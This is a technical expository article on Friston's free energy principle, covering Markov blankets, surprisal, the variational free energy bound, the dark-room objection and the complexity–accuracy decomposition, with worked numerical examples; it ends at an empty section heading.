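# The free energy principle as a variational principle: Markov blankets, surprisal and the free energy bound

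## What the principle claims and the mathematics it needs

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things behave when they stay distinct from their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. He and his collaborators have since extended it to cells, to organisms and, in the most general versions, to anything that persists for a while as a recognisable thing.

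Many theories in biology try to explain what things must do to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reverse the question and ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" For example, if a cell has held together for some time, what must be true of its dynamics, the rule by which its state changes from one moment to the next?

The principle makes four claims. A set of states called a Markov blanket separates the inside of a thing from the outside. An observer can read the states inside as a belief about the states outside. Apart from random fluctuations, the thing follows its most probable path. That path also minimises variational free energy, which depends on the belief and on the thing's own states and is never smaller than a measure of how improbable those states are.

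"Belief" here means a probability distribution over a set of possibilities, as in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023). The term does not imply that anyone holds a proposition to be true, so an oil droplet could have beliefs in this sense.

The free energy principle is a variational principle: out of all conceivable paths, it identifies the one that makes some number as small as possible. Friston and colleagues compare it to the best-known example, Hamilton's principle of least action in classical mechanics. Least action yields a ball's trajectory only once a physicist supplies the mass, the forces and the starting point. The free energy principle likewise yields behaviour only after a modeller supplies a generative model, a joint probability distribution over events outside a system and their effects on it. Friston and colleagues grant that the principle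 is unfalsifiable as mathematics, but data can contradict a particular generative model.

### How the formulation changed

Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006) first stated the principle for brains, in *A free energy principle for the brain*. They took up Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perception is a kind of inference, and argued that the same principles explain how a brain infers the causes of its sensory input and how it learns the causal structure behind that input. By 2010 Friston had brought in action and was stating the principle for self-organising systems in general. He reasoned that an animal survives only within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid improbable ones, that it does this by minimising free energy, and that a system that failed to do so would disperse.

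In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston conceded that this argument was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. The new argument required the system to have a Markov blanket and to be ergodic, which means that the share of time it spends in a state settles down to the probability of finding it there. Friston also held that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances. A cell surface may form one, but a candle flame cannot, because the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern in it almost at once.

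The 2019 monograph dropped the restriction to living things. Friston, in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, set out a theory of every "thing" that has a blanket and a steady state, a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. The monograph derives quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as limiting cases, and nests blankets within blankets, so that the parts of any thing are smaller things with blankets of their own. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, put the resulting claim compactly: whatever attains a nonequilibrium steady state admits a description as performing an elementary sort of Bayesian inference. ("Nonequilibrium" means that the system keeps circulating through its states, although the distribution over them stays the same.)

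Two papers from 2022, published in journals in 2023, shifted the emphasis from steady states to paths. Friston and colleagues gave a shortened derivation for both steady states and whole paths. Friston, Da Costa, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, used paths throughout, which removes the need for a steady state. In a review, Ramstead and colleagues point out that this was partly a return, since the original formulation already used paths and the steady-state version dominated only from about 2012 to 2019. They sort the literature into path-tracking, which uses probabilities of paths, and two steady-state variants, mode-tracking and mode-matching. The most likely external state changes over time in mode-tracking and stays fixed in mode-matching.

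The complaint that real organisms are neither ergodic nor stationary applies to the 2013 and 2019 formulations, but Ramstead and colleagues are right that it does not apply to the one built on paths. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a simulation study, lists other objections that are harder to match to particular versions. Critics have shown that blankets are not the generic case in weakly coupled linear systems, which counts against the claim "almost inevitable". Others describe a "Markov blanket trick", in which someone draws a blanket around part of any system after the fact and can then describe it as performing inference, whatever its dynamics. Moving from states to paths does not by itself answer this objection, which concerns the reading of internal states as beliefs, because every version includes that reading.

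### The principle and theories of the brain

Because the principle began in neuroscience, it often appears alongside two hypotheses about brains. According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, brains combine prior expectations with sensory evidence roughly as probability theory prescribes. Predictive coding is a proposal about the brain's wiring, in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, and the lower areas send back the prediction errors.

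Predictive coding is distinct from the free energy principle. Friston explains in *The Physics of 'As If'* that it emerges from the principle when one adds three approximations. The mean-field approximation treats groups of unknown quantities as independent of one another, the adiabatic approximation separates fast quantities from slow ones, and the Laplace approximation gives every belief the shape of a bell curve. So if neuroscientists found that cortical neurons do not signal prediction errors, that would be evidence against predictive coding but not against the principle. Evidence that brains do use predictive coding is at most indirect support for the principle, which is a claim about things in general.

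### Probabilities, surprisal and divergence

The principle's claims are all about probabilities, and one example introduces most of the vocabulary. A bacterium swims in water that is either rich or poor in sugar, and it has one receptor, which is on or off. The water is rich a quarter of the time. The receptor is on with probability 0.9 in rich water and 0.1 in poor water. Multiplying the probability of each kind of water by the probability of each receptor state in that water gives the probability of each combination.

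| | Receptor on | Receptor off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich water | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Poor water | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

The four inner cells are a generative model because they give the joint probability of a cause (the water) and a consequence (the receptor). The right-hand column is the **prior**, the probability of each cause before any observation. Bayesian inference is the step from the prior to the **posterior**, the probability of each cause after an observation. If the receptor is on, only the first column remains possible, and dividing its entries by their total gives a posterior of 0.225/0.30 = 0.75 for rich water and 0.25 for poor.

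**Surprisal** is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, −ln p. The receptor is on with probability 0.30 and off with probability 0.70, so "on" has a surprisal of 1.20 and "off" has a surprisal of 0.36. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and an event's surprisal grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Friston's earlier papers call this quantity "surprise", but it doesn't refer to the emotion.

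**Entropy** is average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the receptor it is 0.30 × 1.20 + 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.61. A receptor stuck in one position would have an entropy of zero, and one equally likely to be in either position would have 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Low entropy therefore means that a system spends nearly all its time in a few of its possible states, which is how the early papers describe staying alive. The 2013 argument needed ergodicity so that the surprisal of one organism, averaged over a long time, would equal the entropy.

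The **KL divergence** (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution, q, lies from another, p. It is the average of ln q − ln p over all outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in q. From prior to posterior in the example, it is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.25) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.75) = 0.55. Swapping q and p generally changes the value. A fair coin lies 0.51 from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, while the biased coin lies 0.37 from the fair one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and the free energy bound on surprisal relies on this property.

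Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero, and we use a **probability density** instead, which is probability per unit of the quantity. If a temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 36.8 and 37.3 degrees, its density there is 2 per degree, and the chance of finding it in a particular tenth of a degree is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Densities can exceed 1, so the surprisal of a continuous state can be negative; here it is −ln 2 = −0.69. Surprisal also depends on the units, and measuring in thousandths of a degree adds ln 1000 = 6.91 to the surprisal of every temperature. The differences in surprisal between states stay the same, and the dynamics depend on these differences.

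The Markov blanket is based on **conditional independence**. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third when p(first, second | third) = p(first | third) × p(second | third), where the bar means "given". For example, suppose two thermometers hang in a room that is hot or cold with equal probability, and each reads correctly nine times in ten, with unrelated errors. If one reads "hot", the chance that the other does too rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so the readings depend on each other. But if we already know that the room is hot, the chance that the second reads "hot" is 0.9 whatever the first reads. A blanket plays the same role as the state of the room: once we know the blanket's state, the inside of a thing gives no further information about the outside. Friston and colleagues note that if the inside and outside were independent outright, they would be two separate systems.

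### An equation of motion with noise

The remaining tool describes change. Friston and colleagues start from the Langevin equation, which physicists use for anything that moves under a regular influence while random jolts disturb it:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, f(x) the **flow** (the part of that rate determined by the present state) and ω the random **fluctuations**. The authors assume that the fluctuations are much faster than the states. Their values at different moments are then unrelated, and each value is the sum of many small effects, so it follows a bell curve. The curve's covariance, which is its spread when there are several states, is 2Γ.

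Suppose a bead sits in a weak trap at distance x from the centre, with f(x) = −0.5x and Γ = 0.5. At x = 4 the flow is −2, which moves the bead towards the centre at two units per unit of time. Over a short step of 0.01, the flow shifts the bead by −0.02, while the fluctuations add a random kick with a standard deviation of 0.1, five times as large. Over many steps, the kicks largely cancel, but the flow keeps moving the bead in the same direction. Starting from x = 4, the bead is at 2.43 on average after one unit of time, with a standard deviation of 0.80.

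One way to assign probabilities to this motion is to give the probability density of the bead's position at each time. The Fokker–Planck equation governs how that density changes. Wherever the bead starts, the density settles into a bell curve around the centre with a standard deviation of 1, called the steady-state density. The surprisal under it is 0.92 at the centre and 8.92 at x = 4, so the probability density is about 3,000 times lower at x = 4 (a factor of e to the power 8).

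The other way is to ask how probable a whole trajectory is, given its starting point. The surprisal of a trajectory is its **action**, and it grows with the kicks the trajectory requires. A smooth glide from 4 to the centre requires none, so it is the path of least action. Friston and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent for a system of this kind. Their assumptions differ, however, because a system may have well-defined probabilities for its paths without ever settling into a steady state.

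### Notation

In this literature, "system" usually means a thing together with its surroundings, and "particle" means the thing alone, whatever its size. Friston and colleagues sort the system's states into four groups according to which states influence which, and also name some combinations of these groups.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | all states of the system |
| η | external states |
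| s | sensory states: the part of the blanket that internal states do not influence directly |
| a | active states: the part of the blanket that external states do not influence directly |
| μ | internal states |
| b = (s, a) | blanket states |
| α = (a, μ) | autonomous states |
| π = (s, a, μ) | particular states, the states of the particle |
| p; −ln p | probability or density; surprisal |
| q | variational density: a distribution over η, labelled by internal states and read as a belief |
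| F | variational free energy |
| f, ω, Γ | flow, fluctuations, and half the covariance of the fluctuations |

The 2013 paper has ψ for external states and λ for internal ones.

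## Variational free energy as an upper bound on surprisal

The free energy principle describes things as if they kept the surprisal of their states low. Surprisal is often impossible to calculate, so the theory uses variational free energy, which a modeller can usually calculate and which is never smaller than the surprisal.

### Why surprisal is hard to compute

The probability of a sensory state is a sum over every external state that could have accompanied it:

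p(s) = Σ p(η, s), summed over all η

For the bacterium with one receptor, the sum for "on" had two terms, 0.225 for rich water and 0.075 for poor water. Each further unknown multiplies the number of terms. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 unknowns, each with ten possible values, for which the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe. The exact posterior is also infeasible to compute, because Bayes' rule divides by this sum, p(s).

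Friston includes free energy in the theory because of this difficulty. Chris Thornton, of the University of Sussex, had objected that the reduction of surprise seemed to provide the whole explanation and that free energy added nothing. Friston (2010) replied in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* that an agent cannot quantify surprise but can quantify free energy.

### Deriving the bound

Take any distribution q over external states. It can be a bad guess. Free energy is the average, weighted by q, of the difference between two logarithms:

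F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η, s)]

The product rule of probability splits the generative model into p(η, s) = p(η | s) × p(s), so

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η | s) − ln p(s)]

The last term does not depend on η. It is the same for every external state, and averaging leaves it unchanged:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

F = KL[q(η) || p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

A KL divergence is never negative, so F is at least −ln p(s), with equality only when q is the exact posterior. The definition of F in the first line contains neither the posterior nor p(s), so adjusting q to lower F doesn't require calculating either. Lowering F this way reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior.

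Jensen's inequality gives the same result. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the sum for p(s) into an average:

−ln p(s) = −ln E_q[p(η, s) / q(η)] ≤ −E_q[ln (p(η, s) / q(η))] = F

The two sides are equal when the ratio p(η, s) / q(η) is the same for every η, which again happens only when q is the posterior. (If q gives zero probability to a possible cause, the average leaves that cause out and comes to less than p(s). The bound still holds.)

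Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, defines F as the KL divergence of a joint distribution from the generative model. The joint distribution gives all its probability to the sensation that occurred and spreads it over the causes according to q. F is smallest when q is the exact posterior, so Bayes' rule is the solution to a minimisation problem.

### A two-state example

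In a version of the bacterium example with rounder numbers, rich and poor water are equally common, and the receptor is on with probability 0.8 in rich water and 0.2 in poor water. When the receptor is on, the joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for rich water and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for poor. They add up to 0.5, so the surprisal is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 and the posterior is (0.8, 0.2).

For q = (0.5, 0.5), F is 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) + 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) = 0.916. The same calculation for two other beliefs gives the rest of the table.

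| q (rich, poor) | F | Divergence from posterior | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |

In this example, ignoring the receptor and trusting it completely happen to give beliefs that are equally far from the posterior. Certainty that the water is poor would give a much higher free energy, F = −ln 0.1 = 2.303.

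If the water is now rich 80 per cent of the time and the model's prior is (0.8, 0.2) to match, the receptor is on with probability 0.68 and off with probability 0.32. The surprisal is therefore 0.386 for "on" and 1.139 for "off". If the receptor is off and q still equals the prior, F is 1.332. Moving q to the exact posterior, (0.5, 0.5), lowers F to 1.139. No further change in q can lower F, because 1.139 is the surprisal of "off" under this model.

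To get below that, the bacterium needs a different sensation. If it swims until the receptor switches on, the surprisal falls to 0.386. F stays at exactly 1.139 while q is still (0.5, 0.5), and reaches 0.386 only once q has moved to the new posterior, about (0.94, 0.06). Adjusting q is called perception, and changing the sensation is called action. Changing the model can also lower surprisal, as when the new prior reduced the surprisal of "on" from 0.693 to 0.386. Friston assigns such changes to learning and evolution.

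### What the bound costs

The average in the definition of free energy also runs over every external state, so a modeller reduces the computation only by restricting q to a simple family. If q treats de Vries's 80 unknowns as independent, it needs nine numbers for each (the tenth probability follows from the others), or 720 in all. The average is then manageable, provided that ln p(η, s) is a sum of terms that each involve only a few unknowns.

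If a restricted family does not contain the posterior, F stays above the surprisal for every q in the family. For example, suppose a staircase light is on when its two switches are both up or both down, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. When the light is on, the surprisal is 0.693 and the posterior gives probability 0.5 to "both up" and 0.5 to "both down". No q that treats the switches as independent can match this. If such a q is uncertain about either switch, it gives some probability to a mismatched pair, which has zero probability under the model when the light is on, so F is infinite. The best such q is certain that both are up (or that both are down), and its F is −ln 0.25 = 1.386, twice the surprisal.

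De Vries treats the gap between F and surprisal as a measure of the computation needed for inference, and argues that F is a better score for a model than surprisal because it also counts that computation. The argument works for the beliefs a system actually ends up with, since a model with higher surprisal can have lower F if its posterior is easier to approximate. But the gap measures how far q is from the exact posterior, not how much computation was used to find it, so an algorithm that returned the exact posterior would have a gap of zero even if it ran for a year.

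### Where the bound came from

The inequality comes from physics and is older than the free energy principle. In a system at thermal equilibrium, a microscopic arrangement with energy E has probability e^(−E)/Z, with energy in units of the typical thermal energy. Z is a sum over all possible arrangements and raises the same difficulty as p(s). The equilibrium free energy is −ln Z. Kenny shows that the free energy of any other distribution over the arrangements exceeds this by its KL divergence from equilibrium. So a physicist can start from a simple trial distribution, calculate its free energy and adjust the distribution until the free energy stops falling. If we define the energy of an external state as −ln p(η, s), then Z is p(s) and −ln Z is the surprisal.

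*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) traces the trial distribution that turns the sum into an optimisation problem to Richard Feynman's work of 1972, while de Vries traces it to Feynman's work of 1955. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), statisticians and machine-learning researchers adopted the technique in the 1990s. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel used it in 1995 in the Helmholtz machine, a computational model of perception. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes a coincidence in the name, since Helmholtz had proposed both a thermodynamic free energy and the idea that perception is inference, but never connected the two. Neal and Hinton showed in 1998 that the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables,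 minimises variational free energy.

Statisticians usually work with −F, which never exceeds ln p(s). They call p(s) the model evidence and −F the evidence lower bound (ELBO). People who reject all of Friston's claims about living things can still accept and use the bound.

Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often conflate variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy, and that this confused many readers. Friston and colleagues now state explicitly that the two are different. The entropy in F is that of the belief, which is a distribution over external states. Lowering F usually raises this entropy while reducing the entropy of the internal states.

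### From surprisal to entropy

The early papers described staying alive as keeping entropy low. Because F is never less than the surprisal, its long-run average is never less than the long-run average of surprisal. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, describes total surprisal over a lifetime as a measure of how atypical an organism's exchanges with its environment are.

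Average surprisal equals the entropy of the sensations only if they occur as often as the model predicts. In the second version of the example, a bacterium whose receptor is on 68 per cent of the time has an average surprisal of 0.68 × 0.386 + 0.32 × 1.139 = 0.627, which is the entropy of its sensations. If the water is rich only half the time and the model's prior stays at 0.8, the receptor is on half the time. The average surprisal is then 0.763 and the entropy 0.693. The difference is the KL divergence of the actual frequencies from the model's, so when the model is wrong, average surprisal is still an upper bound on entropy, but a looser one.

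This much requires only that the organism's sensations have stable long-run frequencies. The 2013 argument also needed ergodicity, because stationarity (a distribution that stays the same over time) isn't enough. Suppose four in five ponds are always rich, the fifth is always poor, and no bacterium changes ponds. The distribution of sensations across the population never changes, and its entropy is 0.627. But a bacterium in a rich pond has its receptor on 80 per cent of the time, so its surprisal averages 0.536. Its free energy can also average 0.536, less than the entropy it was supposed to bound. It is still an upper bound on the entropy of that bacterium's own sensations, 0.500.

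Friston has said that entropy is the long-term average of surprise "under locally ergodic assumptions". "Locally" presumably means for a limited period, which would allow for animals that grow and age. In the 2022 derivation, Friston and colleagues average F over the steady-state density instead of over time. That average equals the entropy of the particular states without assuming ergodicity, but it describes an ensemble, so applying it to the life of a single organism requires the assumption again.

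### Whose probabilities define surprisal

Surprisal is relative to a distribution, and the literature has used two. In the papers about the brain it is −ln p(s | m), where m is the agent's model of the world. "Model" is used broadly enough that Friston counts the range of wavelengths an animal's photoreceptors respond to as a prior assumption about the light around it. If the model is wrong, common events can have a high surprisal.

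In the physics papers, the steady-state density of the whole system serves as the generative model, so a state has high surprisal if the system's dynamics rarely lead to it. Friston and colleagues also take the surprisal of all the particular states, not just the sensory ones, although the difference disappears when fluctuations are so small that the sensory path determines the rest.

The bacterium's model and the steady-state density can assign different surprisals to the same observation. If the model's prior probability of rich water is 0.8 but the water is rich only half the time, the surprisal of "off" is 1.139 under the model and 0.693 under the actual frequencies. The steady-state density can't be wrong in this way because it isn't an estimate. The physics papers also define q as the exact conditional density, so F equals surprisal.

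"Things minimise surprisal" therefore means something different in each case. In the brain papers it is a claim, which could be false, about what an agent's perception and action achieve. In the physics papers it describes the flow, part of which runs towards states that the system occupies often. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the physical theory assumes a steady state without explaining how a system comes to have one. So it cannot explain why a given animal's steady state includes some conditions and excludes others.

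### The dark-room problem

The best-known objection to the principle depends on this choice of distribution. If animals minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

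Thornton poses a dilemma. If the probability of a sensation is just how often it occurs, the surest way to reduce surprise is to shut out sensation altogether. If the probabilities come from the agent's interpretation of the world, and nothing limits the interpretations, then any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the hypothesis is true by definition.

Friston accepts the model-relative option and separates H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, from H(s | m), the average surprisal given a model. A dark room minimises H(s), but it minimises H(s | m) only for an agent that expects darkness. Similarly, in water where the bacterium's receptor never switches on, the entropy of its sensations is zero. But if its prior for rich water is 0.8, each moment there has a surprisal of 1.139, compared with an average of 0.627 in its usual surroundings. A bacterium with a prior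 of 0.1 for rich water would have a surprisal of only 0.301 there. Friston's real-life example of an agent that expects darkness is the troglophile, an animal adapted to caves.

The notation H(s | m) is slightly misleading. If the average used the model's own probabilities, it would depend only on the model, and entering a room could not change it. The reply works only if H(s | m) is read as a cross-entropy, which averages over the sensations the agent actually has and scores them with the model's probabilities. It then refutes the claim that an agent that minimises surprise must prefer monotony.

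It does not answer the other half of Thornton's dilemma. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities to pixels differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot tries to sharpen the blob's edges and crashes into a barrier. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose texture it finds unsurprising, and the last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But in Thornton's scene, the robot with very low surprise is the one that does nothing, which is useless for filming football. A designer who rejected it would be applying a criterion other than free energy. Clark makes the related point that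 somebody has to specify the niche and the period over which to average.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger will not drive such an agent out of the room, because hunger in an empty room is highly predictable. The usual reply is that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false, because we make no such prediction, or trivial, because one could explain any action by saying that the person predicted doing it.

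Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that organisms have built-in optimistic predictions, for instance of adequate blood glucose even during a famine, and act to make them true. They add that a researcher who has specified an organism and its niche, including its initial expectations, can derive definite predictions about its behaviour. That answers the charge of triviality only if the researcher can establish the expectations independently of the behaviour. This is plausible for glucose regulation, which physiologists can measure, but it is much less clear how anyone could do it for a wish to climb mountains. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, raise this difficulty by imagining a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, which most people would still leave. They also observe that someone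 who predicts drinking too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it, whereas an agent that fulfils its predictions should drink.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue instead that an agent minimising free energy over a long future will explore now, even though this increases its prediction error, because what it learns will reduce the error later. They use expected free energy, which scores sequences of future actions and includes a term that rewards information. This corrects Friston's claim in the 2012 dialogue that agents can minimise free energy from moment to moment and so minimise its average over a lifetime. That claim is right for perception if the sensations are given, but it can fail for action, because an animal that never leaves its burrow has little surprise today and starves next week. Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead the agent should look: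 a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and colleagues give no figure, and if a modeller may choose the horizon after seeing the behaviour, almost any exploration will fit.

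## Three ways of splitting variational free energy

Variational free energy is defined as F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η, s)]. This can be rearranged as a divergence plus a surprisal, which gave the bound on surprisal, as an energy minus an entropy, or as a complexity minus an accuracy. The three expressions are equal, but their terms mean different things. Much of what people say about free energy, such as that it favours simple explanations or that lowering it saves energy, comes from interpreting a single term in one of these expressions.

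### Deriving the splits

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the definition separates at once into

F = E_q[−ln p(η, s)] − H[q]

The first term is the expected energy. By analogy with physics, the energy of an external state η is −ln p(η, s), which is low when the model assigns a high joint probability to η and the observed sensory state s. H[q] is the entropy of the belief, E_q[−ln q(η)].

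The second split uses the product rule in the form p(η, s) = p(s | η) × p(η). The factor p(s | η) is the likelihood, the probability of the sensory state given an external state. Putting this into the definition and grouping q with the prior gives

F = KL[q(η) || p(η)] − E_q[ln p(s | η)]

The KL divergence of the belief from the prior is the complexity, and the average log likelihood is the accuracy. For discrete sensory states the accuracy is at most zero, so it is often easier to quote the negative accuracy, which grows as the belief predicts the sensation less well.

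Factoring the other way, p(η, s) = p(η | s) × p(s), gives the split behind the bound:

F = KL[q(η) || p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

| Term | What it depends on | Computable without the posterior or p(s)? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected energy | belief, generative model, sensory state | yes |
| Entropy | belief | yes |
| Complexity | belief, prior | yes |
| Accuracy | belief, likelihood, sensory state | yes |
| Divergence | belief, generative model, sensory state | no |
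| Surprisal | generative model, sensory state | no |

Neither term of the last split can be computed in a large model, although their sum can. Algorithms therefore use the first two splits, and the last one explains why the algorithms work. Kenny's account of the standard method starts from the energy. If q treats the unknowns as independent, the algorithm updates them one at a time. It averages the energy over the beliefs about all the other unknowns, then gives each value of the chosen unknown a probability proportional to e^(−average energy). No step can raise F, but Kenny warns that the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

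The table also shows how action and perception differ. If an animal changes its sensations while its belief stays fixed, F can change only through accuracy, because complexity does not depend on the sensory state. In the bacterium example with a prior of (0.8, 0.2), complexity is zero when q equals the prior, and switching the receptor from off to on lowers F from 1.332 to 0.500. When q is (0.5, 0.5), the same action leaves F at 1.139, because accuracy under that belief is the same for "on" and "off".

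Perception changes only q, so in statistics any fall in F is a fall in the divergence. In the physics papers, where q is exact, the divergence is always zero and every change in F is a change in surprisal. Friston and colleagues point out this contrast and ask whether it makes the talk of inference "teleological window-dressing". Their answer relies on a comparison with Bayesian filters, algorithms that track a changing quantity from noisy data. Unlike the divergence, the complexity and the accuracy do not vanish when q is exact.

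### The splits in numbers

In the two-state example, rich and poor water are equally common, and the receptor is on with probability 0.8 in rich water and 0.2 in poor water. When the receptor is on, the terms take these values.

| q (rich, poor) | Energy | Entropy | Complexity | Negative accuracy | Divergence | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
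| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) | 0.916 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

The beliefs (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the same free energy and the same divergence from the posterior, but they differ in energy, entropy, complexity and accuracy. The belief (0.5, 0.5) is too vague. It equals the prior, so its complexity is zero, but it predicts the sensation poorly. The belief (1, 0) is too committed. It has the best possible accuracy, but its complexity of 0.693 cancels its advantage over (0.5, 0.5). The posterior has higher complexity than (0.5, 0.5) and lower accuracy than (1, 0), but it has the lowest free energy.

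Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, whether it has become more or less certain. It tracks confidence in this table only because the prior is flat, which makes complexity equal to ln 2 minus the entropy. With a prior of (0.8, 0.2) and the receptor off, the exact posterior is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there from the prior raises the entropy of the belief from 0.500 to 0.693, so the bacterium becomes less certain, but complexity rises from 0 to 0.223.

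### Wrong labels and missing signs

Errors in published versions of these equations can mislead a newcomer. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (McCulloch, 2025), which presents a neural network built on the principle, correctly writes F as the divergence from the posterior plus the surprisal, but labels the divergence "accuracy". These are different quantities, since in the table (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have equal divergences but negative accuracies of 0.916 and 0.223. A program can also compute the accuracy directly, but needs the posterior to compute the divergence.

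Kenny uses "accuracy" for the average error, so a larger "accuracy" means a worse fit. This is harmless once noticed, but a sign error in Millidge and colleagues' section on variational inference matters more. They omit the minus sign before the average of ln p(s | η) and print F as that average *plus* the complexity, although their verbal explanation is right and an earlier equation in the same paper correctly has "inaccuracy". Minimising the printed expression in the two-state example would give q = (0.2, 0.8), so the bacterium would conclude that the water is probably poor when its receptor detects sugar.

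### Complexity and Occam's razor

Millidge and colleagues describe complexity as a regulariser, a term that keeps a fitted belief close to the prior and so prevents it from overfitting the data. Friston and colleagues go further, saying that under the free energy principle everything must give an account of things that is accurate and as simple as possible. This is a form of Occam's razor, and it applies to comparing models as well as beliefs.

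A simpler model has only one kind of water, in which the receptor is on half the time. It has nothing to infer, so its complexity is always zero. After a single "on", its free energy is 0.693, all of it inaccuracy. The two-state model, with the exact posterior, also reaches 0.693, made up of 0.193 of complexity and 0.500 of inaccuracy. Its lower inaccuracy is exactly offset by its complexity. If a second reading from the same water is also "on", the simpler model's free energy is 1.386 and the two-state model's is 1.079 (0.469 of complexity and 0.609 of inaccuracy, after rounding). Including a second kind of water now reduces inaccuracy by more than it adds in complexity.

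If the second reading is "off", the plain model has the lower free energy, 1.386 against 1.833. This fits Occam's razor, but the complexity term does not contribute to the difference. One "on" and one "off" cancel out, so the posterior equals the prior and the two-state model's complexity is zero. Its free energy is higher because it gives more probability to readings that agree. A cause that has no effect on the receptor, such as the colour of the pond, also adds nothing to complexity, since the readings never change the belief about it. Free energy as a whole therefore does act as an Occam's razor, but the complexity term alone measures how far the evidence has moved the belief, so it should not be used to count causes or parameters.

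### Complexity as the cost of changing one's mind

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, treat the complexity term as a cost of revising beliefs, and use it to model people who keep beliefs despite evidence against them. Their agent maximises the utility of a belief minus λ times its complexity. The utility is α times the belief's accuracy plus a term for how much the agent likes holding the belief. If λ and α are both 1 and the agent has no preferences among beliefs, the quantity it maximises is negative variational free energy.

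In the two-state example with α = 1 and no preferences, doubling λ to 2 moves the agent only to (0.67, 0.33) instead of the Bayesian (0.8, 0.2). As λ grows without limit, the agent's posterior approaches its prior. With λ = α = 1, an agent that values believing in rich water, with a utility equal to the probability it assigns to rich water, ends with a probability of 0.92 for rich water. An agent that values believing in poor water in the same way ends at 0.60 for rich water, although both started from the same prior and had the same evidence. Hyland and Albarracin's simulations show this polarisation, and the gap shrinks as λ or α increases. They also let an agent choose between evidence that supports the belief it likes but requires a large revision, and evidence that contradicts that belief but lies closer to its prior. Above a certain λ, the agent switches to the contradictory evidence.

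These simulations use one-step updates about a single binary unknown, and Hyland and Albarracin say that empirical validation remains to be done. The results show that the formula can produce familiar biases, but not that complexity causes those biases in people. Ordinary free energy already includes the full complexity term, and an agent that minimises it over all beliefs follows Bayes' rule. Resistance to evidence comes from setting λ above 1 or from adding preferences, neither of which the free energy principle supplies. With λ above 1, the weighted sum is still an upper bound on surprisal, but with λ = 0.5 its minimum in the example is 0.539, below the surprisal of 0.693.

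### Energy minus entropy as a maximum entropy problem

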